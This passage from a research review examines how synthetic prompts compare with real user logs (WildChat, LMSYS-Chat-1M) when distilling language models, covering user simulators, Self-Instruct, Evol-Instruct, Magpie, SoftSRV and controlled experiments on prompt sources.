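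However, the gap between real and simulated users varies by measure. An automated judge in *ToolTurns* (2026) rated the simulated users more cooperative and wordier than the human reference set, but scored the two within 0.01 to 0.03 of each other on clarity and awareness of context. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling the simulated users to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps.

The procedure for generating prompts adds its own bias. A generator that works from a document writes questions the document answers, and their premises are true because they come from the text. A student might ask how to apply for a grant that ended last year, but a generator that has read only the current rules is unlikely to. Generating questions one document at a time also produces about as many for an obscure page as for a popular one, which would explain the even spread in the Warsaw study.

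Sampling repeatedly with the same instruction tends to produce the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended WildChat requests, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. The average embedding similarity within each group of 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching generators may add less variety than a trainer would hope.

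Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief share a subject, length and style. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so there is still some repetition, but less than the raw figures suggest. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

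Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers involved a river. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. Rewording the request, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, lowered that share to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

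Both papers measured answers to users' requests, not generated prompts. But "write a question a customer might ask" is also an open-ended request, and there is little reason to expect a model's questions to vary more than its metaphors. The usual remedy is to give the model a different topic or document each time.

### Models trained to write like users

If the trouble comes from training models as assistants, one could train a model as a user instead. Naous and colleagues did this with 343,951 WildChat conversations. Their model learned to predict the user's next message, or that the user would leave, from the conversation so far and a one-line summary of what the user wanted. They started from Llama base models and found that these made better user models than versions already trained as assistants.

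The resulting model, UserLM-8b, has 8 billion parameters. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, rated real first messages 90% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 3% for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also had trouble staying in the role of a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o supplied an answer in about 61% of cases, and UserLM-8b in 6%.

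Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse user simulators, but their evidence comes from two pairs of models, which is too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant beat a 1-billion-parameter one on only one. These results are good reason to doubt that a stronger chat model will automatically write more realistic prompts.

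In the most quoted result, GPT-4o was given 65 mathematics and programming tasks to solve in conversation with different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic behaviour, such as revealing the task a little at a time, but some of it may have other causes. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with roughly 85% for the GPT models, and in 43.8% of conversations it added demands that weren't in the task. People also leave out information and add demands, but the experiment included no people, so it can't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with them.

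UserLM-8b has also done less well outside WildChat. When it played a customer in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, it put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers into each turn as people did. The 7-billion-parameter user model in *TRACER* came closer to real customers than the prompted Gemini and Doubao models, which suggests that a user model needs data from the setting it will imitate.

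The Anthropic Fellows researchers ran into similar limits, although their generated opening messages nearly passed for real ones. Their generators did worse on requests to a coding agent than on WildChat-style prompts. When a judge recognised a full conversation as artificial, it mostly cited the harmful scenario or the unnatural way events escalated, and better wording in individual messages can't fix either problem.

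Wu and Khatua's month of working with synthetic data shows how the gap can mislead a developer during training. They wanted a model that comments on Reddit posts as people do. A chat model gave a balanced view when asked about a post on whether social media and politics ruin your life. With a better prompt, it took a side but gave much the same reasons every time. Real commenters also mocked the post's author or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege.

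Wu and Khatua then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and the same amount of compute. The reward, which measured similarity to the target comments, rose steadily on synthetic data and barely moved on real data. A developer who looked only at the synthetic run would have thought the method worked. They also found that GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on neither set, as its own comments were, while human comments were less predictable and covered a wider range. A distilled student only has to respond to human writing, which is probably easier than imitating it.

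### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Few companies publish their logs, so most research on user prompts relies on two corpora. Zhao and colleagues built one of them, WildChat, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. English accounts for 53% of the turns, and 41% of conversations have more than one turn.

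*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side. This site too was free and required no account. About half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B because the site offered it by default.

Both groups warn that their users are unusual. People who find a chatbot on Hugging Face often work in computing, and links on Reddit brought in particular communities. Anonymity may also attract people with requests they wouldn't make under their own name. One prompt for getting sexual content, called Narotica, appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring the two corpora, revealed a cluster in WildChat of requests for help writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster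 in LMSYS-Chat-1M about chemistry.

Visitors to the LMSYS site often came to test models rather than to get something done. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in them. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk, and they caution that the topic shares they report might not reflect real use. Their topic analysis left out messages under 32 characters, which would exclude short prompts such as "Timetable?" and "still broken".

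WildChat has a similar problem with repetition. Naous and colleagues cut its English conversations by about a fifth, from 478,498 to 384,336, by removing near-duplicates. A later release with 4.8 million conversations contains huge spikes of activity that doesn't look like conversation, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part from before September 2024. A random training sample from these logs therefore includes many prompts from a few heavy users and scripts, alongside those from ordinary people.

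### How ChatGPT's users compare

Chatterji and colleagues drew on a much larger population, sampling about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. They had models classify one message from each conversation so that no researcher read the messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ChatGPT sample |
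|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | visitors to a free chatbot on Hugging Face | visitors to a site for comparing models | logged-in adults on consumer plans |
| Programming | 6.7% | the majority | 4.2% |
| How researchers estimated it | classifier on 1,000 conversations, English only | clustering of prompts from 100,000 English conversations | classifier on the full sample |

LMSYS-Chat-1M has far too much programming to represent ChatGPT's users. WildChat's share of programming is closer, although its creators worried that computing professionals were overrepresented, but the same classifier put 61.9% of its conversations under "assisting or creative writing". The categories in these studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

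The ChatGPT sample also leaves out business and education plans, people under 18, anyone not logged in, deleted conversations and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% for programming with an earlier study of Claude, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. They attribute part of the difference to different users. Real user traffic therefore differs between products, and logs from one may be a poor guide to another.

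The mix of requests within a product also changes over time. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of the increase came from existing users, who began using the chatbot differently, rather than from new users. WildChat's original release ends just before this period, so it misses the shift. A developer could still take the proportions from a recent usage study and examples of each kind of request from an older corpus.

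### From different prompts to a worse student

None of these comparisons trained two students on different prompts with the same teacher. The Warsaw study tested a search component, and Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a finished assistant. Even in the related field of training assistants through conversations with simulated users, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is by its own account the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects the assistant.

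A large difference between prompts can have a small effect on a student. If a teacher gives the same answer to "cancl my order" as to a correctly spelled request, and the student learned to read misspellings in pre-training, adding typos to the prompts should change little. The missing calendar questions may also matter little, since a student that has learned to answer questions about timetables can probably read a calendar. Questions that the documents can't answer are more worrying because the teacher should respond to them differently, as in Krishna and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable questions.

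Some differences favour synthetic prompts. For example, few trainers would want the 3,903 copies of Narotica found in real traffic. To show that a student's weakness comes from its prompts, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same model with the same teacher and the same number of prompts, changing only the source of the prompts, and then test both on requests from users.

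## Generating varied prompts from seeds

Most methods for generating prompts vary the model's input for each one so that it doesn't repeat itself. The input may include other prompts, a description of a person, a document or a sample of the questions the student model will face.

### Growing prompts from other prompts

Most of these methods descend from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The team started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. At every step they drew eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had GPT-3 continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. To keep the wording varied, they added a new task to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every task already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words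 they share in the same order, allowing gaps. The process produced 52,445 tasks.

The 175 tasks are the only human material a trainer has to supply, and *REFINE-AF* (2025) still starts from the same ones. These tasks limit variety because six of the eight examples always come from them. The filter doesn't help much because it compares wording, not meaning, so "Write a poem about the sea" and "Compose some verses on the ocean" would both get through.

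GPT-3's inputs also tended to favour one answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues fixed this by having GPT-3 choose the answer first and then write an input to match. The same method could work for a chatbot. A trainer would have to think of a behaviour, such as "the assistant asks for the missing file", and could then have a model write a message that calls for it.

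Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on its own output, so their original experiment wasn't distillation. They came closer to it when they kept the prompts but replaced GPT-3's answers with those of InstructGPT, a stronger model. The resulting model did 10% better in human ratings, whereas using more than about 16,000 tasks had hardly helped. Better answers apparently helped more than additional prompts, which is unsurprising given that only 58% of GPT-3's answers in a sample of 200 were acceptable. Wang and colleagues also warn that the method may do poorly on uncommon requests, because language models do best on what is common in their training text.

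Stanford Alpaca's 52,000 prompts grew from the same 175 tasks, and *WizardLM* (2023) used those prompts as seeds for a method called Evol-Instruct. ChatGPT rewrote them over four rounds, each time following one of six instructions picked at random. Five of these make a prompt harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding material such as code or a table. The sixth asks for a new and rarer prompt in the same domain. The instructions for harder prompts generally allow only 10 to 20 extra words at a time, so difficulty rises gradually. Some human material also enters through the examples for adding code and tables, which read like posts from programming forums, including one that ends by asking for a hint and saying thank you.

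Evol-Instruct produced 250,000 prompts, but it moves them away from short messages like "Timetable?". It also discards a rewritten prompt as too difficult if ChatGPT's reply contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. When a message is missing its attachment, a good reply might be "Sorry, I can't see the file. Could you paste it here?" The filter would discard that prompt, and the student would lose a chance to learn to ask for the missing file.

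*WizardLM* includes an early comparison with user prompts. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 evolved prompts and compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people post their chats with ChatGPT. In human ratings, the model trained on evolved prompts had a win rate 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the researchers' own test and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's 80-question test, where GPT-4 rated the two about equal. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both training sets, which makes the comparison fairer than many. However, a different team trained Vicuna, and its prompts aren't ordinary traffic because people choose which chats to post on ShareGPT.

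### A person or a document as the seed

Persona Hub, from Tencent AI Lab, provides short descriptions of people, called personas, to use as seeds. *Polypersona* (2025), which builds on it, describes a collection of 1 billion personas curated from web data. The public release has 200,000, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). A trainer adds one persona to the instruction, such as "a nurse who works nights", and asks the generator for a problem or request that this person might have. Each persona is meant to reflect a small part of what is on the web, so that together they draw out far more of the generator's knowledge than one fixed instruction could.

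The human input is the web text used to create the personas. Prompts become less varied when the persona descriptions are thin, and *DeepPersona* (2025) argues that current synthetic personas often are, and that they miss the depth and diversity of real people. "A nurse who works nights" changes the topic of a request, but doesn't determine what the nurse has already tried or which half of an error message they pasted into the chat. The generator has to make up these details, and it tends to write complete, polite messages.

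Documents are richer seeds. In *SynthesizRR*, Divekar and Durrett (2024) used them to generate training texts for small classifiers, such as ones that sort product reviews by category. They started with 50 or 100 human-written examples per class. For each example, a search tool fetched dozens of related documents from a large collection, leaving out near-duplicates and poor matches. The teacher, Llama-2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, then rewrote each document as a new example of the class.

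In one case the tool fetched the description of a laptop microphone, and the teacher used it to write a review that praises the microphone for online meetings but complains of distortion. Without a document, the teacher wrote a review by "a very happy customer of this company", which could be about almost anything. There were 3,943 different organisations mentioned in 8,000 human-written product reviews, compared with 2,718 in reviews generated from documents and 480 in those generated from examples alone.

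The effect on students was smaller. The table gives the average accuracy of a student with 435 million parameters over six classification tasks.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written training set | 89.4% |
| Human-written seeds only | 80.3% |
| Texts generated from examples in the instruction | 80.1% |
| Texts generated from retrieved documents | 81.4% |

Training on thousands of texts generated from examples alone did no better than training on the seeds. Adding retrieved documents to the examples gained about one point, which still left the generated texts eight points behind the human-written sets. With Claude Instant as the teacher, both kinds of generated text did worse than the seeds. Documents helped much more when the teacher saw no examples, raising accuracy from 65.3% to 77.3%, although the search still used the seeds.

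The largest gap was in detecting politically biased news. Training on about 500 human-written articles gave 93.2% accuracy, while training on 2,000 articles generated from documents gave 78.5%. The test had only 65 articles, so the gap amounts to about ten articles. It also can't be attributed to the inputs alone, because the teacher wrote each text to fit a label chosen in advance. If an article meant to be biased came out neutral, the student learned from a wrong label. This error doesn't arise in ordinary distillation, where the teacher answers the prompt it is given.

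The examples below illustrate what the methods do to one seed, "How do I cancel my order?" They are invented, not output from the published systems.

| Method | What the generator gets besides the seed | Possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | an instruction to add one constraint | How do I cancel my order if it has already shipped and I paid part of it with a gift card? |
| Persona | "a nurse who works nights" | I ordered two pairs of work shoes to compare sizes before my next run of night shifts. Can I cancel only the smaller pair? |
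| Retrieved document | a shop's terms for engraved goods | Your terms say I can't cancel an engraved bracelet once production starts. How can I check whether it has? |

These prompts are about different things, and a teacher would answer each differently, but all three are first messages that explain the problem in full sentences. A user with two open orders might instead write "cancel it pls" after a long exchange about delivery dates, and the teacher should then ask which order the user means. All three methods could produce such a message, but nothing in them makes it likely.

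### A chat model that writes the user's message

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts without seeds. Chat software wraps each user message in markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and the model then writes its answer. *Magpie* gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues whatever text it gets, each model wrote a plausible user message and then the marker that closes the turn. The message then went back to the same model for an answer. Repeating this with some randomness produced 3 million conversations from the 8-billion-parameter model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter one. Writing the 3 million prompts took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, and answering them took 50 hours.

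Human material still enters through the data Meta used to train the chat models. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models retain an implicit memory of the instructions in that data. If so, Magpie recovers something like the distribution of Meta's training prompts, and its prompts can be only as close to real use as those were.

The prompts are varied. One is an ordinary request for a Python program that totals a customer's order. Another describes a cup of restaurant coffee that is lighter near the surface than further down and asks whether the assistant has ever observed this. In longer conversations, the smaller model sometimes stopped writing as the user, so the researchers had to add an instruction to keep it in that role.

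Filtering removes some of the variety. A model rates each prompt's clarity, with instructions to use "poor" for prompts that are unclear or would need significant clarification. The filter for the smaller model's data keeps only prompts rated "good" or better. This is a sensible way to remove nonsense, but it also removes the vague requests that would show a student how its teacher asks for clarification.

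To compare their data with user prompts, Xu and colleagues trained the same student, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, on each set. Both tests in the table consist of user requests, and a GPT model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 reports the percentage of the student's answers preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard reports the percentage preferred to those of an older GPT-4. The table shows results for the filtered Magpie sets.

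| Training set | Conversations | Who wrote the answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | ChatGPT | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Magpie, 8B prompts | 300,000 | Llama 3 8B chat model | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Magpie, 8B prompts | 300,000 | Qwen2 7B chat model | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Magpie, 70B prompts | 300,000 | Llama 3 70B chat model | 25.1 | 18.9 |

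Magpie's sets give much better results than real users' prompts, with less data, but different models wrote the answers in the sets, so the comparison mixes the effect of the prompts with that of the teacher. In the fourth row, Xu and colleagues kept the 8B prompts but had a Qwen model of about the same ability write the answers. The lead over WildChat on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from about 8 points to 0.4, which is too small to be meaningful.

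Xu and colleagues conclude from this that Magpie's success depends little on who writes the answers. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by a third, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, but the other results support it better. On Arena-Hard, Magpie with Qwen's answers kept 5 points of its 6.2-point lead over WildChat. When AlpacaEval 2 compared the students with Llama 3's own chat model, about 6 points of a 14-point lead remained. Even this remainder may not be due to the prompts, because Qwen2 7B writes in a different style from the GPT models behind WildChat, and the judge may prefer that style. Testing this would require having Qwen2 7B answer WildChat's prompts as well. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that Magpie is an effective way to make training data, but not that its prompts are better than users' prompts.

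The choice between WildChat and Magpie prompts made almost no difference on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. WildChat averaged 62.3, and the two Magpie sets averaged 62.3 and 61.6. Magpie was weak in mathematics because few of its prompts were mathematical. Xu and colleagues generated 150,000 more prompts on mathematics, code and reasoning without any user logs, by telling the model what kind of assistant it was. The score on school mathematics problems rose from 47.9 to 63.1.

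Xu and colleagues also ran Self-Instruct with the same Llama 3 8B chat model and trained a student on 100,000 conversations from each method. The student trained on Magpie data scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.2 for the one trained on Self-Instruct data. They attribute the gap to the seeds, because most of the Self-Instruct prompts followed the seeds' patterns. Some of the gap may again come from the answers, since Self-Instruct also has the model imitate the seeds' answers, and answers in the original data averaged only 19 words.

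### Steering generation toward target questions

A trainer with a sample of the questions a student will face can try to produce more of the same. The simple way is to paste a sample question into an instruction and ask for a similar one. DeSalvo, Kagy and colleagues (2024), in *SoftSRV*, replaced the written instruction with numbers found by training. A language model converts each word of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. SoftSRV skips the words and feeds in 128 vectors that need not correspond to any. It finds them by minimising

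$$\sum_i \ell\Big(H\big(P_\theta(E(x_i))\big),\, x_i\Big)$$

Here xᵢ is a question from the sample, and E compresses it into a single vector. A small network P with adjustable parameters θ expands this vector into the 128 vectors that go into the large model H. The loss ℓ is high when H fails to reproduce the question, and training changes only θ. Afterwards, the trainer feeds in the compressed questions again and samples with some randomness. H fills in the detail lost in compression, which produces a new question of the same general kind.

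DeSalvo and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, had a large model answer the new questions, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 student. In the comparison below, 80% of the training mix was general data, and the rest was either the original or the synthetic questions.

| Benchmark | Original questions | Synthetic questions | Student's score with originals | Student's score with synthetic |
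|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python exercises (MBPP) | 384 | 50,000 | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,473 | 50,000 | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 9,427 | 20,000 | 86.7% | 84.0% |

The first two are problem banks, and there the synthetic questions did better, helped by being far more numerous. On BoolQ, the closest of the three to user traffic because its questions come from anonymised Google searches, the original questions did better. But the synthetic BoolQ questions closely resembled the real test questions. They scored 0.995 on MAUVE, which measures how alike two collections of text are and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.999 for the real training questions. The better result with the originals therefore doesn't show that users' questions contain something a generator can't reproduce.

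DeSalvo and colleagues point instead to BoolQ's wide range of topics and to the passage each question needs. The answers may also be a cause, because the original questions came with the benchmark's answers and the synthetic ones with a model's. A high similarity score does not guarantee that a student will learn as much from synthetic questions as from the originals.

Written instructions did worse than SoftSRV on all three benchmarks. The researchers found it crucial to ask explicitly for a "diverse" set of questions. They also tried having the model criticise and revise its questions over several rounds, but on BoolQ this turned yes/no questions into requests to discuss the passage.

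### Choosing seeds by what the student finds hard

The methods so far pay no attention to the student. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* adds it to the loop. In each round, the student answers all the questions in a seed set, and the researchers compute how uncertain it was, using its average loss on its own answer:

$$-\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_j \mid x, \hat y_{<j})$$

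The loss is high when the student gave low probabilities to the tokens ŷⱼ it wrote. The teacher receives the 1,000 questions with the highest loss and writes a new question and answer from each. The student then trains from its original state on everything generated so far before the next round begins.

In tests on four sets of mathematics and logic problems with students of 7 or 8 billion parameters, random seed selection needed 33 to 100% more data to match the best selection method. Selecting seeds by the student's own uncertainty worked about as well as asking a large model to judge the student's answers, or better, and cost much less. Two methods that also tried to keep the seeds diverse barely beat random selection, perhaps because the generation step is so noisy. The difficulty of a single seed was a poor predictor of the difficulty of the question written from it, but across whole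 batches, harder seeds led to harder questions.

This approach can miss mistakes that the student makes confidently. A student that answers "cancel it pls" by cancelling the wrong order may be quite sure of itself, so its loss is low and the method passes over the example. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, compare the student with the teacher instead. The teacher first divides a subject into topics, and both models take a test on each. For a topic k, the gap is

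$$\Delta(k) = \frac{P_T(k) - P_S(k)}{P_T(k)}$$

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's scores. If the teacher gets 80% and the student 50%, the gap is 0.375. A gap above 0.3 makes the topic a candidate for new training data, with priority for the larger gaps and for topics on which others depend. This catches confident errors, but only on topics the teacher has listed and the seed set covers. Sun and colleagues' *Ask to Distill* goes a step further and trains the generator itself, by reinforcement learning.

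Both selection methods determine how to use a seed set, but they don't add to it. If the set contains no vague requests, they can't detect that the student handles such requests badly.

### Where the added variety comes from

Supporters of these methods argue that personas, documents and target samples bring in information from outside the model. This is their reply to the usual objection to synthetic prompts, that a model can only rearrange what it already tends to write. In support of their argument, the reviews generated from documents named more than five times as many organisations as those generated from examples alone.

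Critics can answer that this information is itself human data. Persona Hub draws on the web, and newer collections of personas use data from people even more directly. *Synthia* (2025) builds its personas from the posts of users on the social network Bluesky. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) samples age, occupation, income and other attributes from census data before a model fills in the rest. SoftSRV needs a sample of the target questions, and Magpie depends on the instructions used to train a chat model.

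As critics point out, none of these methods gets its variety from a model alone. Developers don't necessarily need user logs, though, because they can draw on product descriptions, census tables and web pages instead. The usefulness of this outside material depends on whether it contains the missing information. A census shows how many nurses there are but not what they ask a chatbot. *Synthia* leaves out replies when it builds personas, so it discards the posts that most resemble follow-up messages. A shop's terms include the rules for cancelling an order but not the wording customers use, such as "cancel it pls".

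A sample of target questions can contain this kind of information if it comes from users. The resulting prompts would then be hybrids of real and synthetic data, but the sample might not have to be large. SoftSRV made a useful training set from 384 Python exercises, although such exercises are far more alike than the messages people send to a chatbot.

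## Experiments that change the prompts and keep the teacher

In off-policy distillation, a clean test of whether the source of the prompts matters meets five conditions.

- The same teacher answers both sets of prompts. Otherwise one student may do better simply because it learned from better answers.
- Both students start as the same model and train with the same settings.
- Both sets contain the same number of prompts, and ideally about the same amount of text, because a long conversation gives a student more to learn from than a short one.
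- Both sets go through the same filter. A researcher who removes unclear messages only from the synthetic set has changed more than the source.
- The test requests come from neither source, because a student usually does better on a test that resembles its own training prompts.

None of the experiments below meets all five conditions, though a few come close.

### Early comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT gave early support to the argument for user prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers and from hired writers. They compared the resulting model, InstructGPT, with versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of standard language tasks, such as classifying reviews, rewritten as instructions. On customers' prompts, human judges preferred InstructGPT in nearly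 four out of five comparisons.

Much of that lead may not have come from the prompts. InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and a version without this step was only slightly ahead of the FLAN and T0 models. The training answers differed too, because hired writers wrote InstructGPT's and the public collections came with their own.

Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a chatbot called Koala, one on conversations with ChatGPT, many of which users had shared online, and the other on the same conversations plus several public datasets. On 180 requests that people had posted online, human raters slightly preferred the version trained only on ChatGPT conversations. The added datasets differed in both their prompts and the sources of their answers, so either could have caused the difference.

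Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) kept ChatGPT as the teacher in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Students trained on a broad mix, mostly conversations that users had shared, impressed human raters with their style but gained little on tests of factual knowledge. A student trained on about 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of one such test, Natural Questions, did improve on that test, despite having far fewer prompts. The synthetic prompts had an advantage because ChatGPT wrote them from examples in the Natural Questions collection. Those examples were real Google searches, and so a kind of user prompt.

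### Synthetic copies of user prompts

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) come closest to a clean test of how much the choice of prompts matters in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted to replace users' messages, which can contain names and other personal details, with synthetic ones that serve the same purpose.

The researchers started with the opening messages of English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed duplicates, unsafe messages and two templates that together appeared more than 16,000 times, then kept 180,000 messages for training. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write similar messages, using differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much the model can learn from any single message. The model wrote a million prompts, which the researchers grouped into 1,000 clusters by meaning. Each user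 message counted as a vote for the nearest cluster, and the researchers picked 180,000 synthetic prompts roughly in proportion to the votes.

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every prompt, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student on each set. They did the same with 180,000 FLAN instructions, discarding FLAN's own answers. GPT-4 then judged each student against the FLAN student on 800 user messages held out from training, and against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on the original version of AlpacaEval.

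| Training prompts | Win rate on user messages | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN instructions | 50% | 63.9% |
| User messages | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, before matching the clusters | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Synthetic, after matching the clusters | 67.8% | 71.6% |

The choice of prompts clearly mattered. With the same teacher, student and number of prompts, the student scored much higher when trained on user messages than on FLAN instructions. The lead was still 10 points on a test drawn from neither source. But FLAN is closer to a problem bank than to a modern synthetic set. On MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, it scored only 0.124 against the user messages.

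The student trained on synthetic prompts came much closer to the one trained on user messages. It scored 1.1 points lower on user messages and won 48.0% of the judge's direct comparisons between the two, rising to 49.1% with 300,000 synthetic prompts. The 2.6-point gap on AlpacaEval could be chance, since the test has only 805 requests. The privacy noise also limited the generator. Without it, the synthetic prompts' MAUVE score rose from 0.975 to 0.999, although the researchers don't report how a student distilled from that set performed.

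Matching the clusters raised the win rate on user messages by 5.1 points. The same generator wrote both synthetic sets, so the gain came entirely from choosing which prompts to keep. This supports the idea that some of the harm from synthetic prompts comes from wrong proportions, which a developer can correct with a rough count of what users ask. But the clusters with the fewest votes contained incoherent text, and matching removed most of it, which probably explains part of the gain.

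The synthetic prompts were the better choice for a developer with strict privacy rules. When Yu and colleagues applied the same privacy technique directly to a student learning from user messages and their answers, its win rate was only 60.7%. Answers are usually much longer than prompts, and the researchers suspect that protecting them as well reduces performance further.

However, these prompts are hybrids, because the generator was trained on 180,000 user messages and user messages were also used to select which of its prompts to keep. The experiment therefore shows that a student can do nearly as well without training directly on logs, provided the developer has logs to train a generator on.

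### Who writes the follow-up messages

Yu and colleagues used only opening messages, so their results don't cover later turns. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023) studied whole conversations in *PlatoLM*. They trained a LLaMA model to write the user's side of 20,000 conversations from ShareGPT, much as Naous and colleagues later did with WildChat. This user model, called Socratic, then exchanged messages with GPT-3.5 Turbo until each conversation passed 2,048 tokens. The researchers trained LLaMA students with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 conversations from each of several sources.

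The table gives results on AlpacaEval, which has single requests, and MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations out of 10. Self-Chat and UltraChat are earlier collections in which ChatGPT wrote both the user and assistant turns.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Tokens per conversation | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Self-Chat) | 263 | 9.3% | 3.95 |
| ChatGPT (UltraChat) | 1,442 | 47.6% | 4.72 |
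| People (ShareGPT) | 1,137 | 70.0% | 5.91 |
| Socratic | 2,183 | 71.9% | 5.33 |
| Socratic, after a first turn from ShareGPT | 2,155 | 67.9% | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT, after a first turn from ShareGPT | 2,256 | 66.8% | 5.32 |

Self-Chat's poor result is probably due largely to its short conversations. Length can't explain why UltraChat's student did so much worse than ShareGPT's, because UltraChat's conversations were longer. A student trained on conversations that ChatGPT continued from a real first turn scored 66.8% on AlpacaEval, close to the score for ShareGPT itself. This suggests that UltraChat's weakness on single requests came mostly from its opening messages, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

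The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because only the writer of the follow-up messages changed. Both used first turns from the same source, GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher, and conversations of about equal length. A detector of AI-written text classed 78% of the user messages as human-like when Socratic wrote the follow-ups and 27% when ChatGPT did. The difference between the students on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error. On MT-Bench, which includes a second turn, the student trained with Socratic's follow-ups scored 0.33 higher.

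The 0.33 difference is hard to interpret. The researchers judged each student several times, but their error margins don't include variation between training runs. In another experiment, a student built on Mistral scored 6.42 on MT-Bench when the simulated user was built on LLaMA, 6.68 when it was built on LLaMA 2, and 6.33 when it was also built on Mistral. Kong and colleagues conclude that a user model and a student built on different base models complement each other, because each has knowledge the other lacks. If so, the choice of base model matters about as much as making the follow-ups more human. But scores may instead vary this much from one training run to the next, in which case the 0.33 difference might mean nothing.

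Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers written by people at a software company, was a better source of openings than user logs. Starting Socratic from Dolly gave 74.1% on AlpacaEval and 5.57 on MT-Bench, while starting it from the evolved prompts of *WizardLM* gave 58.4% and 5.01. People wrote Dolly's prompts to train a model, so human authorship may have helped more than real use did. However, people also wrote Dolly's first answers, so the teacher wasn't quite the same.

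### The same prompts with different teachers

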